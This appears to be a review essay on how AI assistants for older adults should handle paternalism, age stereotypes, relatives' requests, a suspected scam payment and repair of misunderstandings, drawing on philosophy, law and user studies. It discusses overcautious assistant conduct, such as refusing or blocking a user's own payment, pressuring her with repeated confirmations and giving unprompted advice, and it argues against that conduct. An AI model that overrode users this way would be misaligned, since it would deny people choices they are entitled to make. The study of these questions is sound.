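A *weak* paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, while a *strong* paternalist also interferes with their ends. If a woman wants to be at the clinic by two but asks for a bus that arrives at ten past, she has picked the wrong means, and telling her so helps her get there on time. If she prefers the bus to a taxi because she enjoys the ride, an assistant that books the taxi anyway overrides her ends.

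In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe makes a related distinction between judging a choice by the person's own standards and judging it by outside ones. He includes the person's "true" or "ideal" self among her own standards. This is risky for an assistant, because with only a few messages to go on, it could attribute almost any sensible wish to her ideal self. Relying on aims she has stated or confirmed is safer.

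*Soft paternalism*, the form of paternalism most relevant to an assistant, allows interference only to make sure that someone is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. Dworkin illustrates it with an example from the 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because they don't speak his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, they have to let him, whereas a *hard* paternalist might stop him anyway. The language barrier justifies using force here, but an assistant can usually just tell the user about the danger.

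Joel Feinberg, the best-known defender of the soft view, worked out what makes a choice voluntary. Arneson writes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, on Feinberg's account, a choice is not fully voluntary if the person is under duress, is mistaken about a relevant fact, is too upset to think clearly, reasons badly or hasn't considered the matter carefully. Few everyday choices would pass all these tests, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be "voluntary enough". The standard rises with the size of the possible harm and how hard it is to undo. An assistant could therefore cancel a haircut without comment, but if a widow asks it to delete every photo of her husband, it should first make sure she knows she can't get them back.

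Some philosophers think this leaves too little room for protecting people. Dworkin, in an earlier essay also called *Paternalism*, argues that appeals to good consequences can create only a presumption against interference, never an absolute ban. Arneson goes further and calls an absolute ban on interference "fanaticism", because an interference can be very slight while the good at stake is enormous. Requiring drivers to wear seat belts, for example, limits their freedom far less than requiring them to follow a particular religion.

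Arneson's argument carries some weight against Feinberg, who was mainly concerned with criminal law. It gives less support to an assistant that overrides its users, because the assistant would have to recognise the few cases where interference does much more good than harm. Dworkin points out that if nobody can tell those cases from the rest, someone who judges rules by their consequences should reject a rule that permits interference. An assistant that knows a user from a handful of requests will often be unable to tell them apart.

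### When a question becomes pressure

A question interferes very little if the user can answer it either way and get what she asks for. The table shows four replies an assistant might give to "Cancel it."

| Reply | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Cancel it, or move it to another day?" | Settles what she meant |
| "The next free appointment is in March. Shall I still cancel this one?" | Gives her a fact she may not know, then leaves the decision to her |
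| "Wouldn't you rather keep it, to be on the safe side?" | Suggests the answer |
| "Are you really sure?" after she has already said yes | Makes her defend her decision |

The third reply is especially unfair to people who tend to say "yes" to questions, because they may end up keeping an appointment they still don't want. The fourth gives the user nothing that would help her reconsider. If she has to answer it before the assistant will cancel, it also puts a condition on her choice, which is another of Dworkin's clear cases of interference.

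No wording is completely neutral, since the assistant has to mention one option first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term *nudge* for any feature of how someone presents a choice that predictably affects behaviour without removing options or significantly changing incentives. Sunstein also counts reminders and warnings as nudges. He and Thaler defend nudges that steer people towards their own goals, but an assistant first has to know those goals. When the woman has said "Cancel it", it makes sense to mention cancelling first.

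Developers can check whether an assistant pressures users by comparing how it handles opposite requests. If it asks for confirmation when people cancel health checks but never when they book them, it may be steering people towards the choice it approves of. There can be a good reason for the difference, such as a long wait for a new appointment. In that case the assistant should mention the wait, which is more useful to the user than asking "Are you sure?"

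### Supporting a decision

The law has addressed a similar problem for people who need help making decisions. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have *legal capacity*, the ability to hold rights and exercise them, on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities explains that legal capacity doesn't depend on *mental capacity*, a person's decision-making skills. The Committee therefore says countries should replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with *supported decision-making*. Support can be as simple as a bank explaining an account in words the customer understands.

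The committee also wants "will and preferences" to replace "best interests" as the standard for adults. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, those supporting the person should act on the best interpretation of their will and preferences. This is close to inferring intent, but supporters must first make a real effort to find out what the person wants.

The UK's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that every adult can make their own decisions. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, nor may anyone do so "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Age or appearance alone cannot establish a lack of capacity, nor can behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

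Under the Act, people lack capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice. A person who can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures counts as able to understand, and someone who remembers the information for only a short time may still be able to decide. If a man with memory problems asks about a bill again after ten minutes, the assistant can repeat the amount and the due date just before he chooses whether to pay.

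When help isn't enough, the Act lets others decide in the person's best interests, taking account of their wishes, feelings and values. The committee rejects this, along with tests of whether someone can understand and weigh information. It objects that such tests are supposed to assess the inner workings of the mind and are then used to deny people a basic right.

The disagreement rarely changes what an assistant should do, because both standards require help first. An assistant also can't reliably judge someone's mental capacity from a few seconds of speech. Most older adults, and most people with low literacy, have no impairment that would raise the issue. If someone with dementia is entitled to support in making her own decisions, there is even less justification for taking decisions away from someone who just reads slowly.

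### The fear of being patronised

*Alexa, I Do Not Want to Be Patronized* (2023) reports interviews with 19 people aged 65 to 86, who also tried a simulated voice assistant. Participants found the assistant useful, pleasant and easy to understand, but they strongly disliked unprompted recommendations and advertising, and often mentioned a fear that it would patronise or manipulate them. They explained these reactions by their need to stay independent, particularly as they grew older.

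The interviews included a story in which an assistant seemed to be eavesdropping, which may have made people more suspicious. Nineteen interviews are also too few to show how common the fear is. But they do suggest that a user who never asked for health advice could trust the assistant less after a tip that a developer considers helpful, such as "Would you like a reminder to drink more water?"

### Elderspeak

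People often speak to older adults in a simplified style called *elderspeak*. It can include a singsong voice, slow speech, short sentences, a small vocabulary, repetition, and endearments such as "dear". *Dialogue Systems, Spatial Tasks and Elderly Users* (Thomas, 2010) reviews research on elderspeak's effects to inform designers of spoken assistants. Speakers use it even when the listener shows no sign of needing it, and several studies found that it reduces older people's confidence in their abilities. Some of its features make speech easier to understand, but others make it harder.

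| Feature | Effect on older listeners |
|---|---|
| Rising pitch at the end of statements | Makes statements harder to interpret |
| Stress on unimportant words | Reduces understanding |
| Very slow speech | Makes it harder to find the main point and remember it |
| Varied vocabulary instead of a small one | Improves understanding |
| Repeating or rephrasing what the speaker has said | Improves understanding |
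| Simple grammar, without cutting sentences short | Improves understanding |
| Checking that the listener is following | Improves understanding |

Much of this evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Susan Kemper and her colleagues, in which one person described a route and another traced it on a map. Older listeners traced the route more accurately when a younger person gave the directions, but they also reported more trouble understanding and expressing themselves. An assistant tested only on task completion could therefore look successful while making users feel less capable.

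One weakness of the comparison is that the older speakers tended to use vague references and ignore requests for clarification, so some of the younger speakers' success may have come from giving better directions. The experiments used human speakers, and a synthetic voice might have different effects.

Thomas also describes research which found that carers tended to ignore signs of independence in older people and respond warmly to signs of dependence, which gave older people less reason to use the skills they had. An assistant could have the same effect by taking over whenever a user hesitates. Thomas recommends *adjustable autonomy* instead, in which the assistant lets people do as much of a task as they can, even when the assistant could finish it faster. This suits a user who wants to learn to send photos herself, but one who just wants a photo sent may find the lesson patronising, so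 the assistant should let users choose.

### Age stereotypes in language models

A language model can also treat older people kindly but as if they were less capable, an attitude psychologists call *benevolent ageism*. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, looked for it in 594 stories by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. A typical prompt was "Generate a 500 word story about online banking for an older adult." The researchers also requested stories for a younger adult or simply for "a person", and the prompts covered 22 everyday subjects.

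When the prompt gave no age, the main characters were mostly young. Stories about older people often dealt with loss, familiar routines and keeping their independence. Younger characters frequently helped them and sometimes made decisions for them. The stories often presented an older person's success as remarkable for their age.

These are stories, so they don't show that the same models would take decisions away from a real user. The wording "for an older adult" could also mean that the story was for an older reader, although the models often made the main character old. The study still shows that a friendly tone doesn't guarantee respect. Sojib and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models expressed less hostile ageism than people did, but about as much benevolent ageism.

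Stereotypes also appear when a model knows whom it is addressing. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined messages that three models wrote for different age groups. The messages for younger groups used more words about innovation and energy, while those for older groups referred more to tradition and experience. The messages for young adults were also markedly less formal.

Speech models add another risk, because a voice can reveal the speaker's approximate age. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these models in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*. In one test, a model heard a speaker and then chose between possible continuations, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it. The models stereotyped older speakers, and did so more when they were also told the speaker's age group in text. When they had only a transcript with no age label, their choices were fairly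 balanced for age. A developer who adds "The user is elderly" to an assistant's instructions, hoping for more considerate replies, may therefore get more stereotyped ones.

The models weren't good at recognising age either. Five of the eight had trouble identifying older speakers, and two others had trouble identifying young adults. Guessing someone's schooling from a message is also unreliable, since fluent writers send short or misspelled messages too. If the guess is wrong, the user gets help meant for someone else, and even a correct guess about age or schooling doesn't show what this person finds difficult.

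Some developers now test for patronising language. *GrandGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests and safeguards for chatbots with older users, treats elderspeak as a policy violation, along with talking to older adults as if they were toddlers or pets, but allows a chatbot to mention physical limitations without mockery. A rule like this can catch "Well done, dear!" but would probably miss an assistant that politely leaves out an option as too difficult for an older person.

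### Adapting to the person

The strongest objection to ignoring age is that some adaptation clearly helps. Hearing and working memory tend to decline with age, and an assistant that speaks quickly to everyone to treat them equally will fail many older users. On a first call, before the assistant has observed how the person talks, it might seem reasonable to slow down for a voice that sounds old.

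The assistant can give much of that help without guessing the caller's age, though. Clear grammar, natural stress and a brief check on important details would suit most callers. The assistant can offer anything beyond that, for example by saying, "I can say that again more slowly, if you like."

The same help can also be welcome to one person and irritating to another. Thomas describes an experiment in which a robot chef asked people to identify cooking tools. Novice cooks did better when the robot described each tool in detail, but the descriptions made no difference to expert cooks. When the researchers rewarded speed, experts found the robot less patronising and more effective without the descriptions, while novices found the opposite.

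An assistant can infer this kind of difference from how people behave. If a user answers before the assistant has finished reading the options, it can shorten the list next time. If he asks to hear something again, it can rephrase it. Wolters and colleagues recommended adapting to behaviour in this way after finding both social and factual speakers among older callers.

Behaviour can also mislead the assistant. A user may have asked it to repeat something because a lorry was passing, so one request shouldn't lead to months of slow, simple answers. The assistant should make small changes and drop them if the user seems impatient. It should also follow direct instructions, such as "Talk normally."

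Ambilduke and colleagues consider adapting to a demographic group appropriate only when the user explicitly asks for it. They didn't create a separate category for older speakers because that would have required assumptions about those speakers' abilities or needs. Under their rule, a user can still say, "Explain it for someone who's eighty and has never used a tablet," but an 80-year-old software engineer won't get the same treatment without asking for it.

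### Explaining a reminder or an alarm

Unprompted help is easier to accept or reject when the user knows the reason for it. In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people aged 65 to 78 to judge explanations from an imaginary home assistant called Rosey. The participants were 11 couples, each with one partner who had mild cognitive impairment, and one person with the same condition who took part alone.

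Each couple chose one routine reminder and one emergency alert from a set of illustrated scenarios. A researcher then read out four explanations for each, based on different kinds of information. For smoke in the kitchen, Rosey's reason was one of these:

- Past conversation: the person had said last week that they forgot to turn off the stove.
- Sensors: the smoke detector had gone off and the kitchen was hotter than normal.
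- Activity: the person had gone to the laundry room while food was still cooking.
- Confidence: Rosey was about 95% confident that there was smoke.

Explanations based on past conversations received the largest share of positive ratings for routine reminders, while explanations based on sensors did for emergencies. Confidence scores came last in both situations. One participant wanted to know what the percentage was based on, and another thought it made Rosey sound overconfident.

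Participants liked a warm tone for everyday reminders, and one woman approvingly compared Rosey to a mother. In an emergency, they wanted to hear what was happening and what to do. One man said he would be angry if Rosey was "too sweet to me when my kitchen may be on fire". A woman whose husband had once left the stove on thought repeated, overly polite warnings "might actually make him feel worse".

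These ratings call for some caution because the explanations differed in more than their source. The stretching reminder was based on a past conversation about feeling sore, while the smoke alert was based on one about a mistake. People may have disliked hearing about the mistake, wherever the information came from. The participants were also reacting to storyboards, and most had a degree.

Many users wanted explanations in stages, starting with a short reason and adding more if they asked. An assistant could say, "Time for a walk. You've been sitting for an hour and a half," and then stop. Stopping there also lets the user say that she has a bad knee today, which the assistant had no way to know.

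### Relatives and carers

Relatives often choose the assistant, set it up and pay for it, but this doesn't give them authority over the person who uses it. If a daughter says, "Don't let Mum order anything online," the assistant can block orders on the daughter's card. Before blocking orders on her mother's card, it needs her mother's agreement or evidence that the daughter has legal authority.

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can give someone that authority through a lasting power of attorney. It can cover her money, her personal welfare or both, and she can attach restrictions. An attorney can make welfare decisions only when she lacks the capacity to make them herself, or when the attorney reasonably believes she does. An attorney who manages her money can make only reasonable gifts from it, to family and friends on customary occasions such as birthdays, or to charities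 she might have been expected to support. She can revoke the power while she has the capacity to do so.

An assistant can't confirm a caller's authority, or what it covers, just because the caller says, "I've got power of attorney." Its provider would have to check the registered document and set the account's permissions to match. For example, a daughter with authority only over her mother's bank account would have no say over which friends her mother phones.

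Even when somebody else has to decide, the Act requires them to consult people who know her, where practicable, including anyone she has named, her carers and her attorneys. If a daughter knows that her mother has always hated hospitals, that is valuable evidence of what her mother would want, but the daughter's own preference for a particular hospital is not.

Another question is what the assistant may tell relatives. Several participants in the study by Mathur and colleagues liked the idea of sharing Rosey's explanations with a partner or adult children. One woman imagined a "quiet summary" of her husband's day, including meals he'd needed reminders about. Another participant thought their daughter would want to know if her mother had skipped lunch.

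However, the participants quoted in support of sharing were all partners without cognitive impairment, and the couples took part together. A husband with memory problems may find it hard to say in front of his wife that he doesn't want her to receive reports about him, so a developer should ask him separately. Mathur and colleagues recommend letting older adults choose what to share, with whom and in how much detail. One participant suggested "no-go zones", such as money, that the assistant would never mention in its explanations.

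If the daughter asks, "Did Mum have lunch?", the assistant should answer only if her mother has agreed to share that. Otherwise it can say, "I can't share that, but I can ask her to ring you." It should give the same reply whether or not her mother has eaten, so that the refusal doesn't reveal the answer.

### An urgent request for money

The woman receives a text from a number she hasn't saved. The sender says she is the woman's granddaughter Anna, has lost her phone, and needs £900 for rent within the hour. The woman tells her assistant, "Send Anna the money. The account number's in the message." The assistant can read this message because the woman has asked it to, but that doesn't give it permission to search her other messages for signs of fraud.

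The best argument for delay is that checking who sent the message could help her do what she intends, which is to get the money to Anna. If a stranger wrote it, paying into that account would defeat her purpose. Her choice may also fail several of Feinberg's tests, since she could be mistaken about who is asking, frightened for Anna and too rushed to think. The loss would be large and possibly permanent, which raises the standard for "voluntary enough" and, under the earlier decision rule, justifies a question even if fraud is fairly unlikely.

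A short pause is also compatible with a strong commitment to personal freedom. Arneson (1980) notes in *Mill versus Paternalism* that Feinberg himself accepted temporary intervention in some cases where a person's conduct might harm only themselves. The UN committee calls for protection against undue influence and lists deception among its signs.

The best argument for compliance is that the money is the woman's and the message may be genuine. People lose their phones, and Anna could lose her room if the rent is late. The woman may already have spoken to Anna, and then the assistant would be doubting a decision that she has checked better than it can. The committee that calls for protection against undue influence also insists that the protection must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". A younger user would be annoyed if an assistant blocked a payment to a relative, and the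 woman's age doesn't give the assistant a better reason to block hers.

Each argument suggests a different reply. The wordings in the table are untested drafts.

| Approach | Wording |
|---|---|
| Delay | "I haven't sent it yet. This isn't Anna's usual number, and it could be someone pretending to be her. Let's ring her old number first." |
| Comply | "Sending £900 to the account in the message. You may not be able to get it back." |
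| Check once, then follow her answer | "This isn't Anna's usual number, so it could be someone else. Shall I ring her old number first, or send the £900 now?" |
| Pressure | "Scammers often target older people. Are you sure you don't want to talk to your daughter first?" |

The third reply gives her the fact she may be missing and a quick way to check it, and it leaves both choices open. It is direct and based on something she can see, which is what people wanted from Rosey's emergency alerts. "I'm 85% sure this is a scam" would be harder for her to judge. The pressure version mentions her age, which is irrelevant to this message, and brings in a relative she didn't ask to involve.

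Ringing the old number won't always settle the matter, because Anna can't answer if she really has lost her phone. The assistant could then suggest another check, such as ringing Anna's flatmate or asking the sender something only Anna would know. If the woman says, "I spoke to her this morning, it's fine," she has answered the concern and the assistant should send the money.

"Just send it, quickly!" is harder, because it doesn't show whether she took in the warning. For a sum this large, the assistant can reasonably repeat the warning briefly, "It may not be Anna. Send it anyway?" If she says yes, soft paternalism requires it to send the money. Arneson's objection is strongest here, particularly if the £900 were her life savings. But an assistant that refused would need to be right about both the message and her state of mind, and it has little evidence about either.

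She could also decide in advance how much protection she wants. On a calm day she might tell the assistant, "If I ever send more than £200 to someone new, make me wait an hour." Feinberg's view allows people to bind their later choices, and the UN committee regards advance planning as a form of support. The wait is then her own rule, so the assistant can remind her of it without questioning her judgement. It should tell her that it is holding the payment, and never pretend that the bank is slow.

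## Recovering from a misunderstanding

Even a careful assistant will sometimes send a photo to the wrong person or set a reminder for the wrong day. It can fix the mistake only if someone notices it and the assistant recognizes the user's next words as a correction. The evidence on older people comes mainly from smart speakers that predate language models, and researchers have tested language models mainly with simulated users.

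### A month of errors with Alexa

*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2024) describes a study that placed Amazon Echo Dot speakers in 15 homes for four weeks. Nineteen people aged 66 to 94 took part, including four couples. Amazon's logs often miss requests that the speaker failed to register, so the researchers built a recorder that started when the speaker's blue light came on and stopped ten seconds after it went out. The recordings also captured what people said when something went wrong.

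The researchers collected 2,552 requests, of which 632 (24.8%) went wrong. The table shows the types of error and how often the person's next attempt worked.

| What went wrong | Errors | Next attempt worked, % |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa heard the words correctly but misread the intent | 204 | 27 |
| Alexa heard correctly but could not do what the person asked | 130 | 11 |
| Alexa did not listen to the request | 69 | 36 |
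| Alexa heard correctly but did not respond | 57 | 18 |
| The person used the wrong wake word, such as "Alexis" | 49 | 31 |
| Alexa transcribed the words wrongly | 40 | 35 |
| Other, such as unfinished or partly heard requests | 83 | 33 |

Nearly two-thirds of the errors happened after Alexa had transcribed the request correctly, so better speech recognition alone would not have prevented them.

Errors also led to more errors. When one man asked about Joe Biden's parents, Alexa misheard "Joe Biden's family" as "virus family" and described a virus. He told it that it had done well at "answering a question I did not ask you" and kept trying, but it failed several more times.

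There are two ways to count how many errors people resolved. Suppose a request fails, a reworded version fails and a third version works. Counting each failed attempt gives two errors, only one of which was followed directly by success, while counting the whole chain gives one misunderstanding, which the person resolved. In the study, 160 of the 632 failed attempts (25%) were followed directly by success. The same 160 successes resolved 46% of the 346 chains. The chain figure is a better measure of whether people got what they wanted, but it doesn't show how many attempts they needed.

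People made no further attempt in 108 of the 346 chains. They tried again in the other 238 and resolved 160 of them, or about two-thirds. The first retry worked 45% of the time, the second 30% and the third 34%.

Users tried to repair 65% of the errors, most often by repeating themselves. Alexa started a repair for only 29 of them, under 5%. Its attempts succeeded more often, but it tended to make them when a request was incomplete, and asking for one missing detail may be easier than correcting a misread intent.

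Practice didn't help much. The error rate stayed between 20% and 30% in all four weeks, and people got no better at fixing errors. One 73-year-old woman said, "you have to say the same thing in 50 million ways". Four weeks is short, but the couples who had used voice assistants before also had mistaken ideas about what Alexa could do.

### "I took my medicine"

Of the 88 failed reminder exchanges with Alexa that Mahmood and colleagues examined, 69 occurred when someone was trying to stop a ringing reminder. People often said "Thank you" or "I got it", but Alexa needed a command such as "Stop" or "Cancel".

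The same 73-year-old woman relied on Alexa to remind her about her medication. When a reminder rang, she told Alexa that she had taken her medicine, and it replied that it didn't know that. She said it again and got much the same answer. She then tried "Cancel medicine", and Alexa asked for the date or time of the event to delete. "Cancel the alert" finally stopped the ringing. On another occasion she said she didn't know how she was supposed to tell Alexa that she had taken her medicine.

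Her first sentence was a good answer to the reminder. It meant that the alarm could stop and that Alexa could record the dose as taken. If Alexa had found a matching event, "Cancel medicine" could have removed tomorrow's reminder too, which her first sentence didn't ask for. When an assistant rejects someone's natural wording, it pushes them to try commands that may do something else.

A language model would probably interpret "I took my medicine" correctly, but it also needs access to the alarm's status and a way to stop it if it is ringing. In the last two weeks of the study, participants could use Alexa connected to ChatGPT. It ran on GPT-3.5, an early model, and answered general questions. People in only four of the 15 homes tried it, partly because they had to open it as a separate Alexa "skill".

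About 31% of people's 64 exchanges with the language-model skill went wrong, compared with 43% of ordinary information questions to Alexa. The next attempt resolved 9 of the skill's 20 errors, compared with 36 of 176 for Alexa. These numbers are small, and people may have asked the two versions different kinds of question. All five cases of misread intent occurred when someone was trying to leave the skill. One woman said "nothing else, thank you", but the conversation continued until she said "Alexa, stop". The language model had improved the answers, but the software around it still required set commands.

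### When the assistant can't remember

Medication reminders are even harder for people with memory problems. In *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025), seven pairs, each made up of a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner (usually a spouse), used a Google Home programmed to check whether they had taken their medication. Over 20 weeks, the researchers found 324 breakdowns in 844 interactions (38%).

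They sorted the breakdowns into four types. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one exchange could belong to several types.

| Type of breakdown | Share, % | Example | What people tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling earlier exchanges | 68 | A care partner asks whether her husband took his morning medication, and the device can't help | Reminding it of past conversations, mentioning the pillbox, asking someone else at home, changing task |
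| Giving explanations | 43 | A man thinks he has taken his pill and asks why the device is asking now | Asking for evidence, referring to earlier conversations |
| Language | 39 | A man asks whether he has taken his heart pill and the device tells him to try again | Simplifying or rewording, sometimes with exaggerated politeness |
| Flow | 21 | A man says he'll check with his wife and the device offers to set a reminder | Repeating the answer, announcing that he has finished talking |

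Many of these repairs failed because the device followed a fixed script, though Mathur and colleagues don't report a success rate. When a care partner gave helpful information about the pillbox, the device could not use it. People also could not correct a medication record after their first answer.

The care partners did much of the work of repairing misunderstandings, and one said the device felt like "another thing I have to manage". Zubatiy and colleagues found that high use in their Google Home studies partly reflected repeated failed attempts, so her difficulty would be easy to miss in a usage log.

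The participants had used Google Home before the study and had helped design the medication system, so new users might have given up sooner. Neither this study nor the one by Mahmood and colleagues measured literacy, and both used assistants less capable than current ones.

### What language models change

A current assistant can remember earlier exchanges and answer "why" questions, so it could avoid many of the breakdowns in the table. But it can remember an exchange and still not know why someone is asking about it. One care partner in the medication study said that when she asked about her pillbox, she sometimes wanted to know whether she was on track with the morning pills and sometimes what was left for the evening.

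Guessing is especially risky with medication. If a man asks whether he has taken his heart pill, "I don't know" may at least prompt him to check the pillbox, but a wrong guess could make him miss a dose or take two. The assistant should say exactly what it knows: "You told me at eight that you'd taken it." If it has no record, it should say so and suggest checking the pillbox, since he may have taken the pill without mentioning it.

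Early results from Robin, the language-model companion on Echo speakers, suggest that breakdowns will continue in different forms. Zubatiy and colleagues report "hallucinated or ungrounded expectations" and confusion over the timing of check-ins, but give no counts yet. Robin speaks to each resident twice a day at times the resident chose. A resident who doesn't reply may have heard everything they needed or may have been out of the room. One participant asked whether she had to do anything or it would "just work".

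### Why corrections don't always work

Language models have trouble with requests that arrive in pieces, which is how people usually correct a misunderstanding. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete tasks into several short messages each. One task was to work out how long a boy would need to make 60 snowballs. A simulated user started with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", then revealed at most one more detail per turn, such as how many snowballs melted.

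The study ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, from programming to summarising documents. The paper summarises the result as a fall in scores from 90% to 65%. Averaged over all the models and tasks, scores fell by 39%, a steeper drop. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received the same short messages as a single list, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Scores fell even when the conversation had only two turns.

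The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their performance in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues identify four causes:

- The models answered too early and filled the gaps with assumptions.
- They relied on their own earlier answers, even wrong ones.
- They gave the first and last messages too much weight and neglected those in between.
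- They wrote long replies, which probably introduced more assumptions.

The third cause is a particular risk for people who mention useful details in passing. If a woman says in her second message that her daughter isn't free before twelve, the assistant may overlook that by the fifth.

The researchers also tried repeating what the user had said. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

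| Model | Everything at once | One detail at a time | All details repeated at every turn | All details repeated once, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

A full recap at the end recovered about half of the loss, but a real assistant can't know which turn will be the last. The only effective remedy the study found for users was to give all the details in one message. That's poor advice for someone who types with difficulty or loses track of a long sentence, so the assistant should gather the details for them.

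### Rewriting the request and training the model

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its average score on four of these tasks fell from above 90% to 48.5% when the details came one at a time.

They blame the way models interpret short follow-up messages. The simulated users never objected to a wrong assumption but gave the next detail, and the models often took that as agreement. Suppose an assistant says, "I'll remind you on Friday afternoon," and the woman replies, "The appointment's at two." She may be confirming the plan or pointing out that an afternoon reminder could come too late.

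Liu and colleagues added a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The second model follows rules drawn from a few earlier failures. Under one rule, it collects details only from what the user said and ignores the assistant's replies. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%.

Giving the assistant a memory system helped much less than rewriting the request. GPT-4o mini improved from 53.6% to 56.5% with stored facts about the conversation, and to 73.9% with the rewritten request. The model usually had the facts already but didn't connect them to the current request.

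Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem on their own, because users' words leave out information. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) give a reason to doubt the claim about training. They trained five small models on maths problems in two stages. The models first learned from examples to wait or ask when details were missing. Each model then practised conversations in which the details came one at a time, and was trained to bring its final answers closer to those it gave when it had all the details at once.

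The trained models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message scores on maths problems. The first stage alone tended to make them hold back too much. The missing details always arrived eventually in these tests, so training could teach the models to wait for them, but no training can recover a detail that the user never gives and the assistant never asks for.

### Finding the wrong guess

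When a user rejects a result, it is often unclear what the assistant got wrong. Starting again gets rid of the wrong guess, but the user has to repeat everything the assistant had understood. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a way to look for the wrong guess and keep the rest.

Suppose the woman asks for "the photo of Anna at the beach last year". The assistant assumes that Anna is her granddaughter, that "the beach" is the one near her home and that "last year" means the last calendar year. Only one photo fits all three assumptions, and she says it's the wrong one. The assistant then counts the photos that would fit if exactly one assumption were wrong. It finds six if it had the wrong Anna, two if it had the wrong beach and one if it had the wrong year.

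If every photo is equally likely and all three assumptions were equally reliable, the chance that assumption *i* is the wrong one is *Nᵢ*/*N*, where *Nᵢ* is the number of photos that would fit if only that assumption were wrong and *N* is the total for all three. The chance is 6/9 for Anna, 2/9 for the beach and 1/9 for the year, so the assistant should first check which Anna she means.

The full method, called Loci, also allows for several wrong assumptions. It gives each possible target a probability *b*(*x*), based on how well the target fits everything the assistant has inferred. The chance that an assumption is wrong is the sum of *b*(*x*) over all the targets that assumption rules out. The assistant drops the assumption if this chance is high, asks the user to confirm it if the chance is moderate, and keeps it if the chance is low.

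In free-form guessing games, Loci needed an average of about 8 further interactions to recover from a wrong guess, compared with 42 when the assistant started again. The difference was much smaller for everyday requests, such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city, which took 2.6 interactions compared with 3.2. Starting again takes less effort when the user has only a few details to repeat. But for someone who speaks slowly or finds questions tiring, avoiding even one repetition may matter.

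Asking the model to find its own mistake was less effective. In the guessing games, Loci needed 41% fewer interactions than the same process guided by the model's own diagnosis. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so a current one might do better. Morosini and colleagues also used simulated users and assumed that confirmations were always correct and users never changed their minds. A real user may say "yes" automatically, or may decide after seeing the photo that she wants a different one.

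### A repair procedure

These studies suggest a six-step procedure. In this example, the assistant has just sent a photo to the woman's former neighbour, and the woman says, "No, not her!" The wording is an untested draft.

| Step | What the assistant does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the signs | Treats "No, not her!" as a correction | Good evidence that older people give such signs, but no test of an assistant that acts on them |
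| Take the blame | "Sorry, I picked the wrong Anna." | Some support from research on voice assistants, little of it with older users |
| Keep what was understood | Keeps the photo and the request to send it, and drops only the recipient | Good results in simulations, none with older or low-literacy users |
| Change the approach | "Shall I send it to your granddaughter, or to someone else?" | Home recordings show that users' own retries often fail; limited evidence for repairs led by the assistant |
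| Undo the action | "I've deleted it from the chat, but she may have seen it." | Evidence of the need, but no test |
| Offer a person | "Would you like to ask someone to help?" | Indirect evidence only |

The order of these steps can change. If the photo is still uploading, the assistant should stop the upload before apologising. It should offer to connect the user with a person only if the other steps haven't worked or the user asks for one.

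In Mahmood and colleagues' recordings, participants showed that they had recognised about 80% of breakdowns, mostly by trying again. They reacted aloud to only 14% of errors. The most common reaction was "no" (27 times), followed by interrupting Alexa (21 times). About a third of the reactions were friendly or neutral, such as laughter, "okay" or "thank you", so a polite reaction doesn't prove that the assistant got it right.

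A person who repeats a request may not have heard the answer, may have forgotten it, or may be rejecting it. If the assistant's last reply plainly answered the question, the assistant can rephrase the answer. If the assistant did something other than what was requested and the person asks again, it should assume that it made a mistake.

Voice assistants used to mishandle even a simple "huh?" In *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez, 2023), researchers said "huh?" when an assistant asked for a missing detail, such as what a reminder was for. In English, Google Assistant mostly treated the word as the answer, and Siri mostly gave instructions for using Siri. A better response would be to ask the question again in simpler words.

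People may give fewer signs that a language model has made a mistake, because a fluent wrong answer is harder to notice than an alarm that keeps ringing. The assistant therefore can't treat a user's silence as approval.

**The assistant should take the blame.** *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* cites earlier research in which sincere apologies and clear ownership of mistakes helped maintain trust. One man in the medication study liked it when the device "apologizes really sweetly". But the assistant also has to fix the problem. The reply "Sorry, I don't know that" left the woman with the ringing reminder no closer to stopping it.

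When an assistant takes the blame for a misunderstanding, it can also leave the user with less work to do. "Please rephrase your request" suggests that the user spoke badly, while "I didn't catch the day" is shorter and makes clear what to repeat. Older people may be quick to blame themselves. One care partner in the medication study, for example, said that she and her husband "just need to know the right words and timings".

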